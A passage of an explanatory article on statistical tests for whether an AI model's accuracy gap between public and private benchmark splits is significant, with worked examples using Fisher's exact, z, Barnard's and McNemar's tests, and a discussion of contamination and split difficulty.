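# Testing whether an accuracy gap between public and private benchmark splits is statistically significant

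## What a gap between public and private scores can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers and companies use to measure and compare AI models. Each item has a rule for deciding whether an answer is right, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of items a model solves. Many benchmarks have a public split, which the owner publishes so that anyone can see what the test looks like and run a model on it, and a private split, which the owner keeps secret. The gap is a model's accuracy on the public split minus its accuracy on the private split, in percentage points.

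Developers train large models on much of the internet, so the training data can include published questions and their answers. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the analogy of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand, so that the score alone doesn't show which student reasoned. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones.

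Exam boards have long faced this problem. The College Board keeps live questions for the SAT, the American college entrance test, confidential. To test a commercial AI model, however, an examiner usually has to send every question to the company that runs it, and the company could log them. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, therefore keeps two secret sets. It sends the "semi-private" set only to companies that agree to retain no data, and reserves a fully private one for its competition. The US standards agency NIST (2026) now offers developers voluntary testing on secret data inside its own environment.

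Whether a benchmark split is private depends on whose model is being tested. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has 338 problems, and its owner has published only 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's questions and can see their statements and solutions, apart from a 50-question holdout, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. For an OpenAI model, only the problems OpenAI can't access count as private.

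Keeping test items private reduces trust somewhat, because outsiders cannot check them for errors or favouritism. A benchmark with both splits lets people compare public and private scores, but they often don't. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC-AGI, found that only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores. In those papers, scores dropped by 10 to 20% from the public split to the private one.

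### The running example

A model might solve 370 of a benchmark's 500 public items (74%) and 330 of its 500 private ones (66%), a gap of 8 points. These numbers are invented but realistic. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) randomly split 1,000 tasks on the use of external software tools in half and found gaps from -0.8 to +9.6 points across 20 models.

On those 1,000 items, the 8-point gap is a fact. The uncertainty arises because people mostly care about performance beyond these particular items. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, treats a benchmark run as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader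 universe of similar questions. The 74% and the 66% each estimate a generalized accuracy. A public-private comparison is used to find out whether those two underlying accuracies differ, and why.

### Four sources of a gap

**Chance** can produce a gap even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a model would solve the same 700 of 1,000 items whether they were public or private, and the benchmark's owner splits the items at random into two halves. One half will nearly always contain more of the 700 than the other. The typical gap is about 2.9 points, and one split in twenty gives a gap larger than roughly 5.7 points in either direction.

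A model's score also varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-Bench-Verified's software-repair tasks. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make output repeatable.

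A difference in **difficulty** may also explain the gap if the owner did not split the benchmark at random. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that the public evaluation set of the first ARC-AGI was generally easier than the private one. Early figures in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* are consistent with this. The program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones, and Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%. The program was a brute-force search over hand-written operations, so it could not have memorised tasks from web text, although its author could study the public tasks. Ryan Greenblatt's system scored 42% and 43%, so a difference in difficulty may not affect every solver equally.

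Benchmark owners can try to make the splits equally hard. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues assigned tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between splits. But splits that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers rated the questions and how hard they were for 22 language models.

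Designers also don't always guess correctly which split will be harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the public environments as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes the public set as harder than the semi-private set. The new private tasks for another benchmark, *Continual-ARC* (2026), were also easier than the public ones, by 3.7 to 5.6 points for GPT-6 Luna, until its makers selected among the private tasks to remove the difference.

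Training and test splits of the same benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction, even when they look interchangeable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested methods for detecting whether OLMo 2, a model with published training data, had been trained on a given split. None could reliably tell the splits used in training from the others, partly because of such differences.

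Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) provide a cleaner measure in *GIM*, a benchmark of 615 public and 205 private problems. They tested every model while all 820 were still secret, so exposure could not have caused any public-private difference. The median difference was still 0.13 on an ability scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3 units, and one in twenty differences exceeded 0.45.

Most people who see a gap think of **exposure**, meaning any way the public items influenced the model. Training on them is the most direct way, but a developer who builds ten versions and keeps the one with the best public score has also used the public items, even if none were in the training data. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) documents this for one entry in an image-analysis challenge. Large design decisions held up on the private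 split but small ones did not, and selecting corrections for their public gain biased their scores upward.

It is less clear how much selection inflates public scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, those entrants were adjusting their models in response to holdout scores, which exposes a model to the test data less than training on the questions and answers does.

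Exposure to benchmark answers does not always widen the gap between public and private scores. Angulo and colleagues list five routes by which answers reach a model, and a private split blocks only the direct one, where the item itself is in the training data. If a model was trained on the documents that the benchmark's owner used to write both splits, both scores rise and the gap does not change. Private items can also leak. Chollet and colleagues estimate that four competitions disclosed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, each revealing a little about the tasks' content. ARC Prize therefore watches for a narrowing gap as a possible sign that its semi-private set is becoming less useful as a held-out test.

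The last source is a difference in **conditions**, meaning how the two splits were run or graded. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one. Land ran the public set himself, while ARC Prize verified the semi-private result under its data-retention rule, which restricted how the solver could work and lowered its accuracy. Some of the 3.2-point gap is therefore unrelated to the items.

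Computing resources alone can change a score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with uncapped resources than with strictly enforced limits. The choice of judge can also change a score. When Bandi and colleagues had three AI judges mark every answer, a model's score moved by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Answer keys change too. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a public score from before the update and a private score from after it would be graded against different keys.

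Good design can rule out some of these sources before any statistical test. If the owner assigns items to the splits at random, any difference in difficulty between them is due to chance. If the evaluator runs both splits together, with the same settings and grader, differing conditions can't explain the gap. A significance test directly accounts only for chance, so if the split was not random or the conditions differed, a significant gap may have nothing to do with exposure.

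### What a significance test calculates

The test starts from a null hypothesis of no difference, which in the running example means that the model has the same underlying accuracy on public and private items. The best estimate of that shared accuracy is 70%, since the model solved 700 of 1,000 items overall.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. It is about 2.0 points for the public accuracy of 74%, about 2.1 for the private accuracy of 66%, and about 2.9 for the gap between them. The gap's standard error is the largest because both scores contribute error to it. Dividing the 8-point gap by 2.9 gives a z-score of about 2.8, meaning the gap is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

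The p-value converts this distance into the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is about 0.006, or 0.007 with a slightly different test. For comparison, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the probability that chance alone produces a z-score beyond 1 in either direction as 32%, and beyond 1.96 as 5%. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is 5%, and the p-value for the 8-point gap is well below it.

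The calculation behind the p-value of 0.006 assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The result does not mean a 0.6% probability that the gap is luck, still less a 99.4% probability that the model trained on the public items. If the benchmark's owner happened to publish the easier items, a model that had never seen any of them would produce the same small p-value.

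The p-value of 0.006 comes from a two-sided test, which counts gaps of 8 points or more in either direction. A one-sided test counts only gaps that favor the public split and gives about 0.003 here. Exposure of the public items should push the gap upward, so there is a fair case for a one-sided test. However, the analyst has to choose before seeing the scores, because switching to a one-sided test afterwards halves the p-value without adding any evidence. Anyone who would also want to explain a gap that favors the private split should use a two-sided test. Patel and colleagues do this in effect, since they plan to review any model whose public and private abilities differ by more than two standard errors in either direction.

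A confidence interval gives more information than a significance verdict alone. The 95% interval for the running example runs from about 2.3 to 13.7 points. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, which agrees with the two-sided test. But it is wide, and the data fit a true gap of 3 points about as well as one of 13.

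### Three data layouts

The right test depends on which results belong together, and the two scores do not reveal that.

In the simplest design, one model answers different items in each split. The data reduce to four counts: 370 solved and 130 missed in the public split, and 330 solved and 170 missed in the private split. The items are not paired, though a results file may list public item 1 beside private item 1 and so on down to row 500. Software for paired tests will accept such a file, but the p-value would depend on the order of the rows, because sorting the private column differently changes which items are matched while the scores stay at 74% and 66%.

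Guides to evaluation statistics recommend pairing, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes as a "free" reduction in the variance of an estimate. They pair two models' answers to the same questions, which helps because models tend to agree on which questions are easy. A public-private gap is the difference between one model's scores on two sets of questions, so that kind of pairing is not available.

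Twin items do create real pairs, because the owner writes each private item to match a specific public one, for instance the same word problem with new names and numbers, and the same model answers both. Angulo and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the evaluator reports scores on original and transformed items side by side. With twins, the totals of 370 public and 330 private items solved no longer describe the data fully. The difference of 40 could come from 50 pairs in which the model solved only the public item and 10 in which it solved only the private one, or from 150 and 110. The first split is far stronger evidence of a real difference.

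In the remaining layout, many models answer the same two splits, like the 20 models of MCP-Atlas or the 47 model configurations on the GIM leaderboard. Each model's public score can be paired with its private score, and results on each item can be paired across models, but the public items have no matching private items. In MCP-Atlas, only one model, Kimi K2.5, scored higher on the private half. The gaps of the other 19 are not 19 separate pieces of evidence, because if the random draw put easier tasks in the public half, it did so for every model. Bandi and colleagues call their gaps audit signals rather than evidence of contamination. Because the models share the same items, the gaps of models that nobody suspects of exposure can be used to estimate how much easier the public half is.

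## Tests for splits that hold different items

When one model answers two unrelated sets of items, the most direct significance test compares the counts of solved and missed items in each set. Its only assumption is about how the benchmark's owner made the splits.

### Reshuffling the split

If the benchmark's owner split a pool of items at random and the public items then had no influence on the model, the model would have given the same answers under a different split. An analyst can therefore keep the answers fixed, redraw the split many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one.

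With eight items, four public and four private, the test can be done by hand. There are 70 ways to choose the four public items. If the model solved four of the eight, one choice makes all four solved items public, and 16 choices make exactly three of them public. A model that solves every public item and no private one has a gap of 100 points, and 2 of the 70 splits (2.9%) produce a gap that large in either direction. A model that solves three public items and one private item has a gap of 50 points, and 34 of the 70 splits (49%) produce a gap at least that large in either direction.

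The same numbers come from an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a lady tasted eight cups of tea and had to pick the four with the milk poured first. The model's results correspond to the lady's choices, and the owner's random split to the random order of the cups.

For the running example the steps are the same:

1. Fix the results: the model solved 700 of the 1,000 items and missed 300.
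2. Draw 500 of the 1,000 items at random and label them public. Every set of 500 is equally likely.
3. Count the draws with exactly k solved items in the public half. Each consists of k of the 700 solved items and 500 − k of the 300 missed ones, so the probability is C(700, k) × C(300, 500 − k) / C(1000, 500), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.
4. Convert k to a gap. The private half gets the other 700 − k solved items, so the gap is 8 points or more when k is at least 370, and −8 points or less when k is at most 330.
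5. Add up the probabilities of all those values of k.

The sum is about 0.007. The formula in step 3 is the hypergeometric distribution, and a test based on it is called Fisher's exact test. On average, 350 solved items land in the public half, with a standard deviation of about 7.2 items, which corresponds to the gap's standard error of 2.9 points.

The calculation does not depend on how hard the items are. If a model solves 700 of 1,000 items, the calculation is the same whether the model had a 70% chance on every item or found 700 trivial and 300 impossible, because the only randomness it uses is the owner's draw. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, prove this by treating the responses as given. Even a lady with a favourite order of cups has a 1 in 70 chance of matching an order that the experimenter picked at random.

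The test requires the analyst to shuffle items the same way the owner split them. Hemerik and Goeman give this as a general rule: the shuffles should copy whatever random assignment the experimenter actually used. If the owner draws the split separately within each subject area, the analyst should shuffle within each area too, and if the owner keeps related items together, the analyst should move them together. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, which swap exactly half of each of the two groups being compared, but Hemerik and Goeman warn that this tends to produce far too many false positives.

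MCP-Atlas is a good benchmark to try the test on, since Bandi and colleagues split its 1,000 tasks at random. Its 20 models have overall accuracies between 40.2% and 82.2%, so the standard error of the gap lies between 2.4 and 3.2 points. The largest gap, 9.6 points, is at least 3.0 standard errors from zero, and its p-value is at most about 0.003, whichever model it belongs to. The gap of −0.8 points has a p-value above 0.7. A gap needs to reach roughly 5 to 6 points to be significant at the 5% level, if the analyst chose the model before looking at the gaps. (The Kaggle study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used the same random-split null.)

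Even an exact p-value can mislead when the split was not random. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a closely related test for benchmarks in which each item has a public form and several freshly written ones. The test randomly relabels which form counts as the public one. In simulations with no difference between the forms, its false-positive rate was between 2.9% and 5.2%, close to the intended 5%. When the fresh forms were harder than the public form by the largest margin the audit had measured, the test rejected the null hypothesis in more than two thirds of audits, although there was no contamination. The p-values were computed correctly, but the null hypothesis was false because the forms differed in difficulty.

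### The two-proportion z-test

Most people use a z-test instead, which replaces the hypergeometric distribution with a normal curve. It needs only a calculator and gives nearly the same answer when the splits are large. There are two ways to calculate the standard error of the gap.

The pooled version uses one shared accuracy for both splits, because the null hypothesis says that they have one. With p for the overall accuracy and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of public and private items:

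SE = √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ) = √( 0.70 × 0.30 × (1/500 + 1/500) ) = 0.0290

This gives z = 0.08 / 0.0290 = 2.76 and a two-sided p-value of 0.0058.

The unpooled version keeps the two accuracies separate:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ) = √( 0.74 × 0.26/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500 ) = 0.0289

Here z is 2.77 and the p-value is 0.0056. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this formula for two models that report scores on different random subsets of questions, and it also applies to one model on two splits. A confidence interval should use the unpooled version, because pooling assumes the gap is zero and the interval covers other possible gaps. In the running example, the interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 2.89, or 2.3 to 13.7 points.

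Fisher's exact test gives a slightly higher p-value than the z-test, 0.007 against 0.006, because solved items come in whole numbers, so the gap can only change in steps of 0.4 points (7.6, 8.0, 8.4). Fisher's test includes the whole probability of a gap of exactly 8.0, while the z-test's smooth normal curve includes about half of it. The mid-p value, which gives the observed result half weight in the exact test, is 0.0059.

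The two standard errors can differ greatly when one split is tiny. Suppose a benchmark has 12 public items, as FrontierMath does, and 300 private ones, and a model solves all 12 public items and 200 of the private ones. The unpooled formula gives the public accuracy a standard error of zero, since 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the resulting z-score is 12.2. That result is useless, because 12 questions can't justify so much certainty. The pooled formula is a rough approximation here and gives a z-score of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.015. By exact calculation, the chance that 12 items drawn at random from the 312 would all be ones the model solved is about 0.9%.

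### Small splits and extreme scores

Suppose that a model solves 18 of 20 public items and 12 of 20 private ones, a gap of 30 points. Five reasonable-looking tests give five different two-sided p-values:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| z-test, unpooled | 0.020 |
| z-test, pooled | 0.028 |
| Fisher's exact test, mid-p version | 0.037 |
| Barnard's test | 0.039 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.065 |

At the 5% level, four of them call the gap significant and one doesn't.

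Barnard's test starts from a different picture of where the data come from. Fisher's test holds the total number of solved items fixed, here at 30 of 40. Barnard's test lets the total vary and treats each split as a set of independent draws from a population, with the same chance of success on every draw. It goes through every possible value of that shared chance, calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and reports the highest. (The table uses the version that ranks results by their pooled z-score, and the highest probability occurs at a shared chance of 50%.)

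Statisticians have argued about these two tests since the 1940s. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, found no consensus method. Fisher's test is easy to compute and never exceeds its stated false-alarm rate, but it often stays well below that rate, so it misses real differences. With four items in each split, a one-sided Fisher's test at the 2.5% level can reject only when one split is all solved and the other all missed. Barnard-type tests usually have more power. Fay and Hunsberger recommend them to people who want that power, and the mid-p version to people who don't need a strict guarantee on the false-alarm rate. In calculations they cite, the mid-p test kept its false-alarm rate at or below 5% in 90 to 95% of 3,125 combinations of sample size and accuracy.

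For a random split of a fixed pool, however, there is good reason to prefer Fisher's test, because Barnard's test can give too many false alarms. If a model always solves the same 30 of 40 items, a random division into two halves of 20 puts 18 solved items in one half and 12 in the other, or a more uneven split, 6.5% of the time. Barnard's test assigns the 18–12 result a p-value of 0.039, so at a 5% threshold it would give a false alarm 6.5% of the time. Its guarantee on the false-alarm rate depends on independent draws, which a fixed pool does not provide. If the owner wrote or generated fresh private items from the same source as the public ones, the draws are closer to independent and Barnard's test is a reasonable choice.

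A permutation test on right-or-wrong scores runs the reshuffling procedure on a computer, and its p-value approaches that of Fisher's test as the number of shuffles grows. In the running example, about 70 of 10,000 shuffles would produce a gap of 8 points or more. The usual formula adds one to both the number of extreme shuffles and the total, so the p-value can never be zero.

Confidence intervals have trouble with small splits too. A model that solves 20 of 20 public items and 20 of 20 private ones has an unpooled standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the evaluator had proved that the gap does not exist. Newcombe's interval avoids this. It starts with a Wilson interval for each accuracy, which contains every true accuracy that a z-test would not reject, using the standard error that each candidate accuracy implies:

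( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. Newcombe's method then takes the distances from each score to the ends of its Wilson interval, squares them, adds them and takes the square root. The lower limit of the gap uses the public score's lower distance and the private score's upper distance, and the upper limit uses the reverse. Two perfect scores out of 20 give an interval of −16 to +16 points, which fairly reflects how uncertain the gap still is after 40 correct answers. For 18 and 12 out of 20, the interval is 2.9 to 52.5 points. In the running example it is 2.3 to 13.6 points, almost the same as the simple interval.

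Newcombe's interval for 18 against 12 excludes zero, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.065. Intervals and tests from different methods can disagree near the significance threshold. Fay and Hunsberger found an example in standard software. For 7 successes in 262 against 30 in 494, the usual two-sided Fisher's test gives p = 0.04996, but a 95% interval built from the same test includes "no difference". An analyst with a borderline result should name the methods used for the p-value and the interval.

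Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against normal approximations for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred questions. They tested the approximations on simulated evaluations, where the true accuracy was known. For each of 100 true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval for a single accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%, while Wilson intervals did well.

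Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar simulation for two accuracies measured on separate sets of questions, as in a public-private gap. When the sets were small, the normal interval again covered the true difference far less often than it should have. Intervals derived from Fisher's test, which describe the difference as a ratio of odds, were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates on the results. For the running example, the public accuracy then follows a Beta(371, 131) distribution and the private accuracy a Beta(331, 171) distribution. If the analyst draws a few thousand pairs of values from these distributions, the public accuracy is higher in about 99.7% of them. This is the probability that the underlying public accuracy is higher, which a p-value does not provide, but it does not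 explain why the accuracies differ.

Their argument has less force for large splits. They accept that normal approximations work with thousands of questions, but deliberately name no cut-off. With 500 items per split and accuracies around 70%, the methods agree to within a fraction of a point, so the choice hardly matters. But even in a large benchmark, the samples can be small when the analyst tests for gaps in particular areas. For example, financial tasks make up 10 to 15% of MCP-Atlas, which is about 50 to 75 tasks per split.

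### Partial credit

Fisher's and Barnard's tests need items that are scored right or wrong, but many benchmarks give partial credit. MCP-Atlas checks each answer against a list of factual claims, scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages the scores. Bandi and colleagues count a task as passed if the average is at least 0.75, so an analyst can test either the pass rates, with Fisher's test, or the average scores. The pass rate is the main reported result, but it discards information by treating a score of 0.7 the same as a score of 0. The analyst should choose which to test before seeing the gaps.

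The shuffling method also works unchanged for average scores. The analyst pools all the item scores, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and records the difference in averages each time. Fisher described the same procedure in 1936 for the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. The method needs the score of every item, whereas a test on right-or-wrong results needs only the totals.

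For fractional scores, a z-test also works with a few hundred items per split if its standard error comes from the actual spread of the scores. The right-or-wrong formula, which uses p(1 − p), assumes every score is 0 or 1, so it gives the largest variance possible for scores in that range with a given average. Suppose the averages are again 74% and 66% on 500 items each, but the scores have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.32. The correct standard error is 2.0 points, which gives a z of 4.1. The right-or-wrong formula gives 2.9 points and a z of 2.8, so it understates the evidence for a gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* identifies this mistake in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models.

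Repeated runs also produce fractional scores. A model that solves an item in three of five runs scores 0.6 on it. The analyst should average each item's runs and treat the averages as the data. Five runs on 500 items yield 2,500 answers, but a test that counts them as 2,500 separate items will make the standard error too small.

### One-sided tests

A one-sided test makes sense because exposure should push the gap in one direction. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) used one to study test items known to have appeared in the training data. It compared accuracy after removing those items with accuracy after removing the same number at random. Removing contaminated items should lower accuracy, so the paper tested only for a drop, at a strict 1% significance threshold. On a test set of 300 items, one of its training mixes showed a significant drop.

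A one-sided test suits a public-private gap if the split was random, both halves were run under the same conditions, and the only suspected cause is exposure of the public items. It doesn't suit a gap where the private items may have leaked or the analyst is unsure which split is harder. In the running example, a gap of −8 points would get a one-sided p-value of about 0.997, so a surprising result would appear non-significant.

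Fay and Hunsberger point out that researchers who run a two-sided test nearly always go on to say which side is higher. They are choosing among three conclusions: public higher, private higher, or not enough evidence. Used this way, a two-sided test at the 5% level amounts to two one-sided tests at 2.5% each. A one-sided test at 5% therefore doubles the rate of false alarms in the direction of interest, and a fair comparison with a two-sided result would run it at 2.5%. With splits of equal size, the one-sided p-value of Fisher's test is exactly half the two-sided one. With unequal splits it may not be, and some software reports two-sided p-values that can't safely be halved. In one of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, 5 successes out of 9 against 7 out of 7, a two-sided exact test gives p = 0.0496, but half of that is not a valid one-sided p-value. Running the one-sided test directly avoids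 this problem.

### The row-order mistake

When an analyst runs a paired test on unrelated splits, row order determines which items are paired and can change the result. McNemar's test, which is designed for matched items, ignores pairs in which the model solved both items or neither. It then checks whether the remaining pairs divide evenly between those where the model solved only the public item and those where it solved only the private item.

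Suppose a model solves 9 of 10 public items and 3 of 10 private ones. Here 1 means solved and 0 means missed:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Private, solved items first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private, solved items last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

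With the solved private items first, the model solves only the public item in six pairs and only the private item in none. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. With the solved private items last, the counts are seven and one, and the p-value is 0.070. The model, its answers and its scores of 90% and 30% are the same in both files, but the gap is significant at the 5% level only in the first. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.020 for both.

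The effect grows with the number of items. In the running example, if the solved items are at the top of both columns, 40 pairs have only the public item solved and none have only the private item solved, so McNemar's p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹². If the private column is sorted the opposite way, the counts are 170 and 130 and the p-value is about 0.02. A random order usually gives a p-value near the correct 0.006, which makes the mistake hard to notice. A paired t-test has the same flaw.

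Fay and Hunsberger list reproducibility among the properties people expect of a test, meaning that two statisticians who apply it to the same data should get the same answer. They exclude one otherwise excellent test because it settles borderline cases with a random number. When comparing 1 success out of 6 with 7 out of 9, two researchers using that test would reach different verdicts 42% of the time. McNemar's test has a similar problem on unrelated splits, because its result depends on how the spreadsheet is sorted. A quick check is to shuffle one column and run the test again. If the p-value changes, the test is using pairs that the data do not contain.

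## Tests for public items with private twins

When the benchmark owner writes each private item to match a public one, the items are paired, and McNemar's test is appropriate. Each pair has one of four results: the model solves both twins, only the public twin, only the private twin, or neither.

Suppose the running example consists of 500 twin pairs. The model still solves 370 public items and 330 private ones, and one table that fits those totals is:

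| | Private twin solved | Private twin missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public twin solved | 280 | 90 | 370 |
| Public twin missed | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

The 280 pairs in which the model solved both twins add equally to both scores, and the 80 in which it missed both add nothing to either. The gap comes entirely from the 140 discordant pairs, in which the model solved exactly one twin, and equals (90 − 50) / 500, or 8 percentage points.

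The null hypothesis is that the twins are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels "public" and "private" within a pair would not change the probability of any result. A discordant pair is then equally likely to favour either side. Quinn McNemar based his 1947 test on this idea. If 140 discordant pairs split 90 to 50, the p-value is the probability that 140 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly.

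### The exact form and the chi-squared form

Let b be the number of pairs in which the model solved only the public twin, c the number in which it solved only the private twin, and n = b + c. Under the null hypothesis, b follows a binomial distribution with n tosses and a probability of one half. If b is the larger count, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × ( C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n) ) / 2ⁿ

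For 90 against 50 it is about 0.0009.

The approximate form uses the fact that b has an average of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2 under the null hypothesis. Measuring b's distance from its average in standard deviations gives

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 40 / √140 = 3.38

and a p-value of 0.0007. Software usually reports the square of z, here 11.4, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the same p-value. Some programs first subtract 1 from the difference between b and c. This continuity correction moves the p-value to 0.0010, close to the exact one.

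The choice between the exact test and the approximation matters when there are few discordant pairs. For the seven-against-one split in the row-order example, the exact p-value was 0.070, but the uncorrected approximation gives 0.034. *evalci* uses the exact form only below 25 discordant pairs, and *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) uses it only below 10. A computer can calculate the exact form for any number of pairs, so there is little reason to approximate. The exact test tends to be overcautious, though. The mid-p version is less so, and it gives 0.0007 for 90 against 50.

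With five or fewer discordant pairs, the exact test cannot be significant at the 5% level, because even if all five favor the same split, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A benchmark with thousands of twins can have this few discordant pairs if the model solves nearly every item.

A one-sided test drops the factor of 2. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses this version to check only whether a modified model has lost accuracy. The conditions for using it on a public-private gap are the same as for unrelated splits.

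### How much pairing helps

Other tables with the same totals give stronger or weaker evidence:

| Only public solved | Only private solved | Correlation between twins | Standard error of the gap | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.73 | 1.5 points | 5.2 | 0.0000002 |
| 90 | 50 | 0.34 | 2.3 points | 3.4 | 0.0007 |
| 126 | 86 | 0.00 | 2.9 points | 2.7 | 0.006 |
| 150 | 110 | −0.23 | 3.2 points | 2.5 | 0.013 |

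The counts of 126 and 86 are what an analyst should expect if the results on the two twins were independent. The model solves 74% of public items and misses 34% of private ones, and 0.74 × 0.34 × 500 is about 126. McNemar's test then gives a z of 2.75, almost the same as the 2.76 from the unpaired test, so pairing doesn't help when the twins' results are independent.

Real twins usually do have something in common. A hard problem tends to stay hard after someone changes the names in it, so the model solves both versions or misses both, and fewer pairs are discordant. The formula for the gap's standard error includes this agreement, with r for the correlation between the twins' results:

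SE = √( ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2r √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ) ) / n )

Here n is the number of pairs. When the two accuracies are similar, the variance shrinks by a fraction of roughly r. A correlation of 0.34 therefore removes about a third of it, and narrows the 95% interval for the gap from 2.3–13.7 points to 3.4–12.6. (The next section covers what this does to the number of items a test needs.)

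An analyst can calculate the standard error without the correlation by scoring each pair +1 if the model solved only the public twin, −1 if it solved only the private twin, and 0 otherwise. As *When LLMs get significantly worse* shows, the average score is the gap, and the average squared score is the proportion of discordant pairs. The variance for one pair is that proportion minus the square of the gap, here 0.28 − 0.0064. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives the same standard error, 2.3 points.

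A negative correlation, as in the last row of the table, would mean that the model was less likely to solve one twin if it solved the other. An analyst who finds one should first check that the pairs are lined up correctly in the file.

### A twin study with discordant counts

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, provides real counts. The original problems come from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems. Their twins come from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 1,000 pairs with each of three methods. Kutakh tested whether the methods differed from each other in how often a change broke or fixed an answer, and found no significant difference (p = 0.096). The same counts allow a McNemar test of the originals against their twins:

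| Method | Only original solved | Only twin solved | Gap | Unpaired z-test | Exact McNemar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 18 | 5 | 1.3 points | p = 0.08 | p = 0.011 |
| Writing one program | 31 | 14 | 1.7 points | p = 0.04 | p = 0.016 |
| Writing code step by step | 25 | 11 | 1.4 points | p = 0.12 | p = 0.029 |

With pairing, all three gaps are significant at the 5% level. Without it, only one is.

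These McNemar p-values are too small because the test treats the 1,000 pairs as independent, but some pairs share an original. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each problem, and the sample includes 11 variants of one problem about corn and cannoli. Both code-writing methods failed 9 of the 11, although they nearly always solved the original. For the one-program method, up to 9 of the 31 pairs in the "only original" column may therefore reflect a single misreading. Without that problem, the counts could be as close as 22 against 14, with a p-value of 0.24. The step-by-step method missed all eight copies of another original but solved five of the eight variants, which account for 5 of the 11 pairs in its "only twin" column.

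The altered twins in GSM-Symbolic have also been public since 2024, so developers could have trained a 2025 model on either version of an item.

### Partial credit and repeated answers

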